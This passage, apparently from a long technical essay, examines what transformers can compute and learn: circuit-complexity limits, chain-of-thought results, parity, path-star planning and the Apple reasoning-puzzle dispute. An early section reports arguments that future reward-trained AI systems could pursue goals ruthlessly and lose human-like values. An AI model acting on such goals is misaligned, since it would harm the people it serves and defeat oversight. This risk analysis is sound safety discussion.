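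Cotra pointed out that a tenfold speed-up is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten researchers get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one, while a single researcher working ten times as fast would get the full tenfold gain. AI can offer both greater speed and greater numbers, so a collective of AIs could avoid some of the losses that limit large human organisations.

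But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a copy has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, and an automatic check can recognise the solution. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If all the copies start from the same wrong assumption, the chance may stay close to one in 1,000. The collective route therefore looks most promising for problems with reliable checks and many possible approaches, and least promising where every copy lacks the same ability. For example, if individual agents cannot learn from experience, a thousand of them working together cannot either, unless their shared records preserve knowledge as a company's files and procedures do after its staff leave.

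### Would a successor keep human-like values?

Marblestone's worry about systems that learn only by trial and error applies more to some of these successors than to others. The kind of system Tworek wants could pick up human-like values by starting from human text, although later learning might change them. A system that never learned from people would not have that starting point. A large collective of today's models would keep whatever values the individual copies have, but might behave differently as a group.

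Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger break from today's models. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) holds that human intelligence comes from a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which differs from language models and is more powerful. In 2025 he argued that language models have human-like motives largely because they learned to imitate people. He expected a brain-like system that learned from reward to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless its designers worked out how to give it something like human social instincts.

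If Byrnes is right, the good behaviour of current models is little reassurance about their successors. Erdil and Kokotajlo also thought this question important, and disagreed about how much it means that today's AIs mostly seem nice. The extended recipe raises a milder version of the problem. Developers keep adding reinforcement learning to models that began by imitating people, so human-like values could weaken gradually without a change of paradigm.

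The indirect route could also leave safety researchers little time to study small, weak versions of a successor. Developers have built enormous data centres for language models, and they could use them to scale up a better algorithm soon after a model or a person discovered it.

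## What a transformer can compute in principle

The critics so far have mostly pointed to things that today's models do badly. A stronger objection would be a proof that no setting of a transformer's weights lets it do some task. A network's "expressivity" is what it could compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. The theorems about expressivity rule out much less than people on either side of the debate sometimes suggest.

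### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a very simple network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The network has a single hidden layer and computes

G(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For any continuous function f and any tolerance ε, some finite number of terms and some choice of weights make G(x) differ from f(x) by less than ε at every x in the range. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result for a broader class of functions in the same year.

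The case of one input shows why this works. If w is very large, σ is almost a sudden step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a slightly later step from it makes a block, and blocks of the right heights can approximate any curve, like the bars of a chart. Ten blocks, each as high as the curve at its midpoint, follow x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.1, and a hundred blocks follow it to within 0.01. This crude method soon becomes impractical with more inputs, because at ten blocks per input, two inputs need 100 blocks and 20 inputs need 10²⁰.

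Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem for transformers in 2020. It covers continuous functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same fixed length. A transformer with enough layers can approximate any such function with as small an average error as desired, provided its input includes the position of each vector.

Their construction first uses feed-forward layers to round each vector to the nearest point on a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible sequences. Attention layers then give each position a number that identifies both its own vector and the whole sequence around it, so that "her" gets one number in "Anna lost her" and another in "Peter met her". Further feed-forward layers turn each number into the required output. In effect, the network stores a table with an entry for every possible input, and it needs more layers as the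 table grows.

### A table of every ten-token text

The size of such a table shows why the theorem settles little. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a list of 50,257 tokens, so there were 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token texts. To predict perfectly from ten tokens of context, a table would need a row for each text, listing the right probabilities for the next token, which is about one row for every thousand atoms in the Earth.

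No amount of text could fill this table. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then another 1.9 trillion, which together would cover fewer than one row in 10³³. Most of the rows are gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens were plausible at each position, 10²⁰ rows would remain, about six million for every training token. A useful predictor therefore has to fill in rows missing from its training data, using patterns in the rows that data contains. Universal approximation does not help with this, because it starts from a function that is already fully specified.

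The theorem also sets no practical limit on the size of the network and does not show that gradient descent would find the weights. It gives no reason to prefer transformers either. Cybenko's network has no attention and only one hidden layer, and Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous curve. If anything, this counts against the claim that transformers are necessary in principle, since many other systems could represent the same functions.

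### A fixed number of layers

Universal approximation allows a different network for each function and level of accuracy. Developers use one network on texts of many lengths, so theorists have also studied what a fixed transformer can compute as its input grows, and they have found limits.

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone reads out a long series of swaps, such as "first and second" or "second and fifth". A person can find the final order by making the swaps one at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. The large K2 model has 61 layers whether it reads ten swaps or 10,000. It can work on all the swaps at once, but a single pass can run at most 61 layers of computation in sequence.

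To make this limit precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of connected gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A yes-or-no problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of the following kind can solve it at every input length:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
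- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The basic method is to replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over the whole text. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit also has constant depth.

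The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length, so going from 1,000 tokens to a million doubles it. If the number of bits is fixed, the transformer falls into a weaker class called AC⁰, which has no majority gates. One reason is that it can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because each position's share rounds to zero. Unlimited precision can make a transformer much more powerful, but researchers generally consider it unrealistic.

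TC⁰ is an upper limit that real transformers may not reach. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ if its vectors can grow with the length of the text. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), researchers conjecture that transformers with fixed-length vectors cannot solve them all.

### Why five cups are hard

A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can track two cups because it only has to count the swaps, since an odd number reverses the cups and an even number doesn't. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters in a way that nobody knows how to reduce to counting.

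A circuit can still avoid working through the swaps one at a time by combining the first two into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, then combining the results in pairs. This reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. The problem is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains, David Barrington proved in 1989 that combining a series of rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve this problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹. Restricting the series to swaps doesn't make the problem easier, since four swaps or fewer can produce any rearrangement of five objects.

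The limit is also rather loose in practice, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. If each round of pairing took five layers, a transformer with 61 layers could do 12 rounds, enough for 4,096 swaps. The theory suggests that a fixed transformer must fail at some length, but that length could be well beyond anything a user needs. A model may also fail much earlier if it does not learn the pairing method in training.

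### Is the limit proved?

The swap problem lies outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Most researchers believe they are, but nobody had proved it by August, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was still open whether TC⁰ equals P. P contains both classes and consists of the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would therefore also have shown that TC⁰ differs from P.

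AI has since answered many old questions about computation, but apparently not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought researchers closer to deciding whether P equals NP. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another major conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, so the proof doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹ (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The new limits on constant-depth circuits in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) apply to AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. According to *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026), researchers still don't know whether ACC⁰, which lies between those two classes, can compute majority.

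The autumn's results also showed that such conjectures can be false. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, the circuit argument no longer rules out a single pass following any number of swaps.

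### Writing down each step

A chain of thought removes the difficulty, because the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap and read it back.

| Swap | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and fifth | B E C D A |
| Third and fourth | B E D C A |
| First and fifth | A E D C B |
| Second and third | A D E C B |
| Fourth and fifth | A D E B C |

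To write each new row, the model needs only the previous row and the next swap, so every swap takes the same small amount of work. If a row takes six tokens, 1,000 swaps take 6,000 tokens, and the model runs its 61 layers 6,000 times. Because each written token becomes part of the input, a result can now depend on up to 366,000 layers in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends this idea from cups to any algorithm. It shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a simple control unit and tapes for memory. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head on each tape, may write a new one, and moves the head one cell to the left or right. For each step, the transformer writes one token that records the new symbols and moves.

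The hard part is working out which symbol is under the head, since the text records changes to the tape rather than its full contents. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves puts it at cell 1. The transformer then has to find the previous time the head was at cell 1, which was after the first move, and look up what the machine wrote there.

Attention computes averages, not sums, which makes the two visits harder to match because the average move is 1 after one move but 1/3 after three. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a function they call the layer-norm hash. The function takes the average move x and y = 1/i, where i is the number of moves, forms the vector (x, y, −x, −y), and scales it to length 1. The first move gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and the third gives (1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3). Both scale to (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), so the query matches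 the key and attention finds the earlier visit.

### How much each length of chain adds

A transformer's computational power depends on how the number of steps it writes grows with the input length, n. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Precision grows with log n |
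| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Precision grows with log n |
| Proportional to n | The swap problem and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Precision grows with log n, and the positive results use idealised attention and normalisation |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | The same |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Idealised attention with unlimited precision, or ordinary attention with precision that grows with log n |

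These proofs use an idealised form of attention in which each head attends equally to the positions that match best and ignores the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also stopped each position from attending to itself and let each layer normalise part of a vector separately. These are small changes to a real transformer, and only the positive results need them. For logarithmic chains, they gave a slightly looser limit than the one in the table. Their limit is the set of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n.

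For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain has only about ten steps, too few to write down 1,000 swaps. A linear chain is long enough, but whether it adds to what the model can do in a single pass depends on the same unproved conjecture, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

The polynomial result is the most impressive, because P includes most of the algorithms people use. But a polynomial number of steps can still be enormous. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 10¹² of them for an input of 10,000 tokens, and a model that writes one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, would take more than 300 years. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. An ordinary program that does a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes, so for work like this the extended recipe's tools matter much more than the length of the chain.

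Models can also add sequential steps without chain of thought. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token, and others that carry an internal state from one step to the next. A written token holds about 15 bits of information, while the internal vector in the survey's example holds about 41,000, so these models could pass on far more at each step.

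### Can many short chains replace a long one?

Developers can also use computation to run many copies of a model at once. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this can make up for a short chain of thought.

In one problem from Mirtaheri and colleagues, a network consists of two separate paths with 100 links each. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start of one path and the far ends of both, and has to work out which end is connected to the start. The researchers assumed that each step of a chain of thought can look up the neighbours of one point. With 99 lookups, a chain can follow the path and always get the right answer, but with 49 or fewer it does no better than a coin flip, and taking a majority vote among a million such chains doesn't improve the result.

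They also proved a more general result that replaces this assumption about lookups with another unproved conjecture about TC⁰. For problems of this type, one chain of polynomial length is enough, while a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does little better than guessing as the problem grows. In experiments on related problems, both a small transformer they trained and an open reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 sometimes needed many more chains to make up for a small cut in chain length.

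This limits what a company can gain by running more copies that work separately. A team whose agents read each other's results is different because each agent can start where the last one stopped, so the team follows one long chain.

### Models of a fixed size, and agents with memory

Most of the positive results let numerical precision grow with the length of the text, but a real model stores its numbers in a fixed format. In a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so a model that counted by adding ones could not count past 2,048.

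What a transformer can compute depends on details such as numerical precision and whether it receives information about word order. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied the original 2017 design with numbers in a fixed format and no information about word order. They proved that if such a model never stops writing, it eventually repeats the same tokens forever, and that it cannot tell whether a text contains more of one token than another. Real language models receive information about word order, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. With that information and unlimited precision, the same architecture can be Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

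Qiao, Yu and colleagues studied a more familiar design in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026). It uses the same rotary position method as the K2 model. They pointed out that many earlier proofs build a new transformer for each maximum input length. They proved that one fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. For example, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has a different answer for each number of ones, but when the input is long enough, rounding makes the model unable to distinguish some of these sums.

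Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues showed that in a transformer with L layers, changing one token of a text of length n changes the final output by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the model. As n grows this approaches zero, so the model can no longer give the right next token a clear lead over the others when the answer depends on a single digit far back in the text. The result says very little about practical lengths, however. With 61 layers, and leaving C aside, the bound only falls below 1 for texts of more than about 10¹⁵² tokens.

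Li and Wang had proved in 2025 that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can be Turing complete. They let the context window, the text the model can use at once, be as long as the computation needs. The model uses this window as a queue, taking symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. This does not contradict the result of Qiao and colleagues, who required a standard design to handle every length by itself.

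An agent can avoid the problem by keeping the long record in external memory while the model works on a short piece at a time. A coding agent does something similar when it keeps its results in files. Qiao and colleagues proved that for any Turing machine there is an agent with the same computational power, built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools.

Every general-purpose programming language is also Turing complete, and a blank computer is no closer to superintelligence merely because some program would make it superintelligent. The proofs specify weights that carry out a chosen algorithm, but they do not show how to find an algorithm for good scientific judgement or whether training would produce one.

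### Do these limits rule out advanced AI?

Some people have used the limits of a single pass to argue that language models, and agents built on them, can never do complex work reliably. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes one of the clearest arguments of this kind. A model with d-dimensional vectors performs roughly N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, regardless of its content. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model on two 17-token prompts, a request to explain renewable energy and an algebra problem, and both took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. They concluded that a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a task needs more than roughly N²·d operations.

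The argument is basically right when the model must answer after a single pass. Some problems need more operations than one pass provides, and no setting of the weights can change that. If a user demands an immediate yes or no to a hard enough problem, the answer will sometimes be a guess.

The argument fails when the model can write more than one token, because N²·d is the computation needed to produce a single token. The paper's first example is listing every string of k symbols from a given set. This takes exponential time, but the list is also exponentially long, and the model makes another pass for each token of it. The paper applies the same limit to the question of how many such strings exist, but that number can be found by repeated multiplication, which is how we know there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts without listing them.

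Their second example is matrix multiplication, which takes n³ operations by the usual method. That is within the limit even for a single pass. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens. N² is then at least 400 million, while n³ is a million. Matrix multiplication also doesn't require n³ operations, since Fortnow lists an OpenAI algorithm that needs only slightly more than n^2.25.

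Sikka and Sikka then argued that agents can't check each other's work. Their example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say would require comparing it with every other route, about 10¹⁷ in all. But an exact method from 1962 takes about 400 million steps, and an agent could write and run a program for it in moments. For other tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

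Sikka and Sikka discussed reasoning models only briefly, and gave two reasons to think that longer chains of thought would not help. The first was that each step still has the same limited complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows why this does not matter in principle, since each step of a Turing machine is simpler still. The second was that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical objection to any model that has to do a very long calculation in its own text. It is much weaker against agents that can run programs, and Sikka and Sikka accepted that several language models together can do more than one can alone.

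Other impossibility arguments use computability theory to construct, for any given model, questions that it must get wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that such theorems must be applied with care in practice. As its title suggests, errors that no model can avoid entirely may still be very rare.

The relevant comparison for superintelligence is with people, who can also take only a limited number of steps. Sikka and Sikka mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Solving it with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, or about 12 days for a person making one move a second. A limit that applies equally to people, transformers and every other computer cannot show that transformers will stay below human ability.

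## Whether training finds what the network could represent

Expressivity proofs use hand-chosen weights, so a transformer may be able to represent a simple solution that gradient descent never finds. Learnability concerns whether training finds good weights with feasible amounts of data and computation.

### Parity, where a near miss earns nothing

The parity problem is to determine whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd. The rule is easy to write down, and a transformer can represent it in a single pass. In the version that is hard to learn, only some of the bits count, and the learner has to work out which ones from examples.

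Suppose the list has eight bits, of which bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 count. For 11010100, three of those four are ones, so the answer is "odd". A learner that has picked out bits 1, 4 and 6 but missed bit 7 is wrong whenever bit 7 is a one, which is half the time, so it does no better than a coin flip. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none until the whole set is right. If 16 of 40 bits count, there are about 63 billion possible sets.

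*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved that methods that use slightly noisy gradients and see only the final answers cannot solve such problems in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes the worst possible noise. The examples do contain enough information, since solving them as a system of linear equations reveals the secret bits quickly.

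Training is much easier if the text shows intermediate steps. In the eight-bit example, the text could give the parity of bits 1 and 4, then of bits 6 and 7, then of those two results. Each step depends on only two earlier items, and the learner gets credit for each correct step. With 16 relevant bits out of 40, there are 15 steps, and the learner has at most 1,431 pairs to choose from at each step. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole chain in a single update of its weights. Their model had the rule for combining two bits built in, so it only had to learn which positions to attend to.

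### A universal learner, if the text contains the steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extended this idea to every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Given training texts suited to the function, even a simple linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it as closely as desired. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs and picks the token with the highest score.

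The proof breaks the computation into tiny logical operations. If the text records the result of each one, predicting the next token requires only a single operation, which a linear predictor can learn. But for a chain of 1,000 steps to be entirely right 99% of the time, the proof requires an error rate of at most one in 100,000 at each step.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains the steps. Malach's proof obtains such text by simulating the target program and recording what it does, so somebody must already have the program. Malach pointed out that if a program for AGI exists, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from the right data. But nobody has a record of that program's steps, and people leave out much of their thinking when they write. The theorem therefore supports sufficiency in principle, but it is little evidence about whether training on existing text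 would suffice.

The text can skip some steps, but the remaining steps become harder to learn. If each written step combines k bits instead of two, a parity problem with n bits needs only about n/k steps, but for methods like gradient descent the work needed to learn each step grows exponentially with k. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) analysed learning when the steps are visible and when the learner sees only questions and answers. They described a simple family of predictors that can represent any computation and that a learner can train efficiently when the steps are visible.

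Malach also trained a 775-million-weight network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that showed every step of the working. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4. This is good evidence that training on detailed steps can matter more than the architecture, although the network could only multiply.

### Chains longer than the training examples

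Even if a model trains on text that shows its steps, it may face problems that need more steps than any it has seen. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track an object through a series of rearrangements, as in the puzzle with five cups. Earlier proofs about training covered only problems that a transformer could also solve in a single pass. A transformer cannot solve this tracking problem in a single pass unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

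How far the learned method extends depends on how many different moves lead from one state to another. On a clock with six hours, only one turn of the hand leads from 2 to 5. A model trained on short examples of this kind of problem could also solve much longer ones. With five cups, 24 different rearrangements move a cup from second place to fourth. When many moves lead to the same result, irrelevant parts of the text draw away some of the model's attention, and it can only handle problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

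Huang and colleagues got around this by having the model solve problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then train on its own solutions. They proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to a maximum set by the size of the problem's vocabulary, so ten rounds could multiply the length by about 1,000. The proof covers only a tiny model and an artificial task with one correct result at each step. Still, it shows that the training text need not contain the longest chains if the model can extend shorter ones.

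### The path-star graph

The order of the text matters too. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple planning puzzle on which next-token training fails. They asked whether training produces a good predictor at all, whereas LeCun's argument about accumulating errors assumes that a model predicts each token fairly well and eventually makes a mistake.

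A path-star graph has a central point with d arms. The model receives the links in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. In this invented example with two arms, the centre is 7 and the goal is 23:

31→58, 7→44, 9→23, 12→31, 44→9, 7→12

The answer is 7, 44, 9, 23. It is easy to find by working backwards from 23, because only 9 leads to 23, only 44 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 44. Working forwards from 7, the only difficult choice is the first one, between 44 and 12.

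During training, the model always sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 9, it sees 7 and 44, so it only has to look up the link that starts with 44. It can predict 23 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

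Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to plan only from the first choice. To make that choice reliably, it has to trace the whole arm back from the goal before it writes anything. If its method gets even one link wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary point, so training barely rewards an almost correct method, as with parity.

With two arms, the model therefore chooses 44 or 12 at random and follows that arm to the end. Half the time it writes the correct path, and half the time it writes 7, 12, 31, 58. With d arms, its accuracy is 1/d. This failure barely lowers next-token accuracy. On a path of 20 points with two arms, a model that sees the correct path so far gets the first point after the centre right half the time and the other 18 right every time, which is an accuracy of 97%. When the model writes the path itself, it gets only half of the paths right.

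Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. A small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba (an architecture without attention) all did about as well as guessing. The failure therefore comes from the training method rather than the transformer. The table gives the accuracy of the GPT-2 model with standard training and with two changes.

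| Arms | Points on the path | Guessing | Standard training | Correct prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

To hide the correct prefix, they replaced the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model had to work out every point from the graph. This stopped the cheat, but some graphs then became too hard to learn. Writing the path in reverse, from the goal back to the centre, makes every point easy to predict from the one before, and is still ordinary next-token training.

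A model with a chain of thought could likewise write the path backwards before giving the answer. The result therefore doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, which requires the steps to come before the answer that depends on them.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the puzzle as a proposed counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn any task. The counterexample is good if the text gives only the graph and the forward path. But Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they noted that a model that had already learned path-finding from worked examples might succeed.

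They suspect that something similar happens with novels. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to have been a double agent. The novelist had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal, but a model given the betrayal as context can learn to predict the revelation without learning to plan it. They did not test this, and they consider it unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text.

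### Predicting further ahead

Another remedy is to make the model predict several tokens at once. In multi-token prediction, the network has k output layers, and the m-th predicts the token m places ahead. The loss at position i is

−(1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(tᵢ₊ₘ | t₁ … tᵢ)

With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested different values of k in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms and five points per path. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while training to predict two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples.

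To explain this, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three points. Suppose the correct path is 7, 44, 23. When the model predicts 44, its second output must also predict 23, which it can copy from the question. This teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only needs to find the point that leads to 23, which is 44. With next-token training alone, the two layers have to learn their parts together, and neither gets a clear training signal of its own. The researchers found a similar pattern of attention in an eight-layer transformer.

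Multi-token prediction does more than prevent the cheat. The researchers also tested graphs that branch at every step, where the model can't just copy the next link. Next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most cases. On 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens. The gain was much smaller on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

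In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the next-token loss and added a second loss for predicting the model's own internal state. During training, a small extra network takes the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position. This encourages each vector to summarise everything in the earlier text that matters for what follows. The added loss has vectors as targets, as in LeCun's JEPA, but the model still has to predict the actual tokens.

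This method solved nearly 100% of path-star puzzles with up to seven arms. Teoh and colleagues also trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was always legal, with or without the extra loss. But when random detours replaced three-quarters of the turns, the standard model completed 85% of routes validly, while the models trained with the new method and with multi-token prediction each completed 95%.

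The benefit was much smaller for general language models. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of web text, the best version averaged 59.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for standard training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Planning failures may matter less in ordinary text, or these mostly multiple-choice tests may not detect them.

Neither method fits the strict definition of pretraining alone, because the loss includes more than next-token prediction. But both use the same text, still train the model to predict the next token, and let it write one token at a time. If superintelligence needed one of them, pretraining alone would be insufficient in the strict sense, but developers would have to change little about how they train models, since DeepSeek-V3 already used multi-token prediction.

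Developers can also change the network and keep the loss. In a standard transformer, the same vectors have to both predict the next token and store information for later ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) found that separating these jobs improved predictions at every model size tested, up to 1.7 billion weights.

### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

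In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that reasoning models had not learned general methods either. The researchers tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules: the Towers of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

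Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, models without reasoning did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. In two of the puzzles, the models failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them the solution method. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

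In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. In the Towers of Hanoi, N discs need 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs take about 41,000 tokens, but 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

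The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The token limit does not explain why most models failed with fewer than nine discs, since even nine discs take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". The programs the models wrote show that they knew the method, but they could have memorised it because the algorithm is famous, and writing an algorithm is not the same as carrying it out.

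A model can still be reasoning when its accuracy suddenly collapses, because small errors add up over many moves. If it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it will solve the puzzle with five discs 86% of the time, with eight discs 28% and with ten discs less than 1%. This doesn't explain the shorter chains of thought or the early mistakes in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the early mistakes occur because larger river puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. That would fit the theory, in which learning a method depends heavily on seeing its steps.

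The models in the study are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against a fundamental barrier to solving new puzzles, but the games in that test don't require a model to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. An agent can handle that kind of task by writing a short program and running it.

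## Whether training on human text limits a model to human ability

Even if a model learns everything it can from human text, its abilities may not exceed those of the people who wrote the text. The argument is that next-token training rewards a model for writing what a person would have written, and a perfect copy of a person has only that person's abilities. The copy could work faster and remember more, but given a problem nobody has solved, it would write what people usually write about unsolved problems.

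### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing one like it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the list multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model predicting the page sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. With much larger primes, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is extremely hard.

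A lot of ordinary text is, to some degree, harder to predict than to write. Researchers can write the results section of a paper by reporting what they saw, but the model has to predict those results. A poet can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with one forward pass per token. Even human errors can be hard to predict, because the model has to infer which mistake a particular writer will make.

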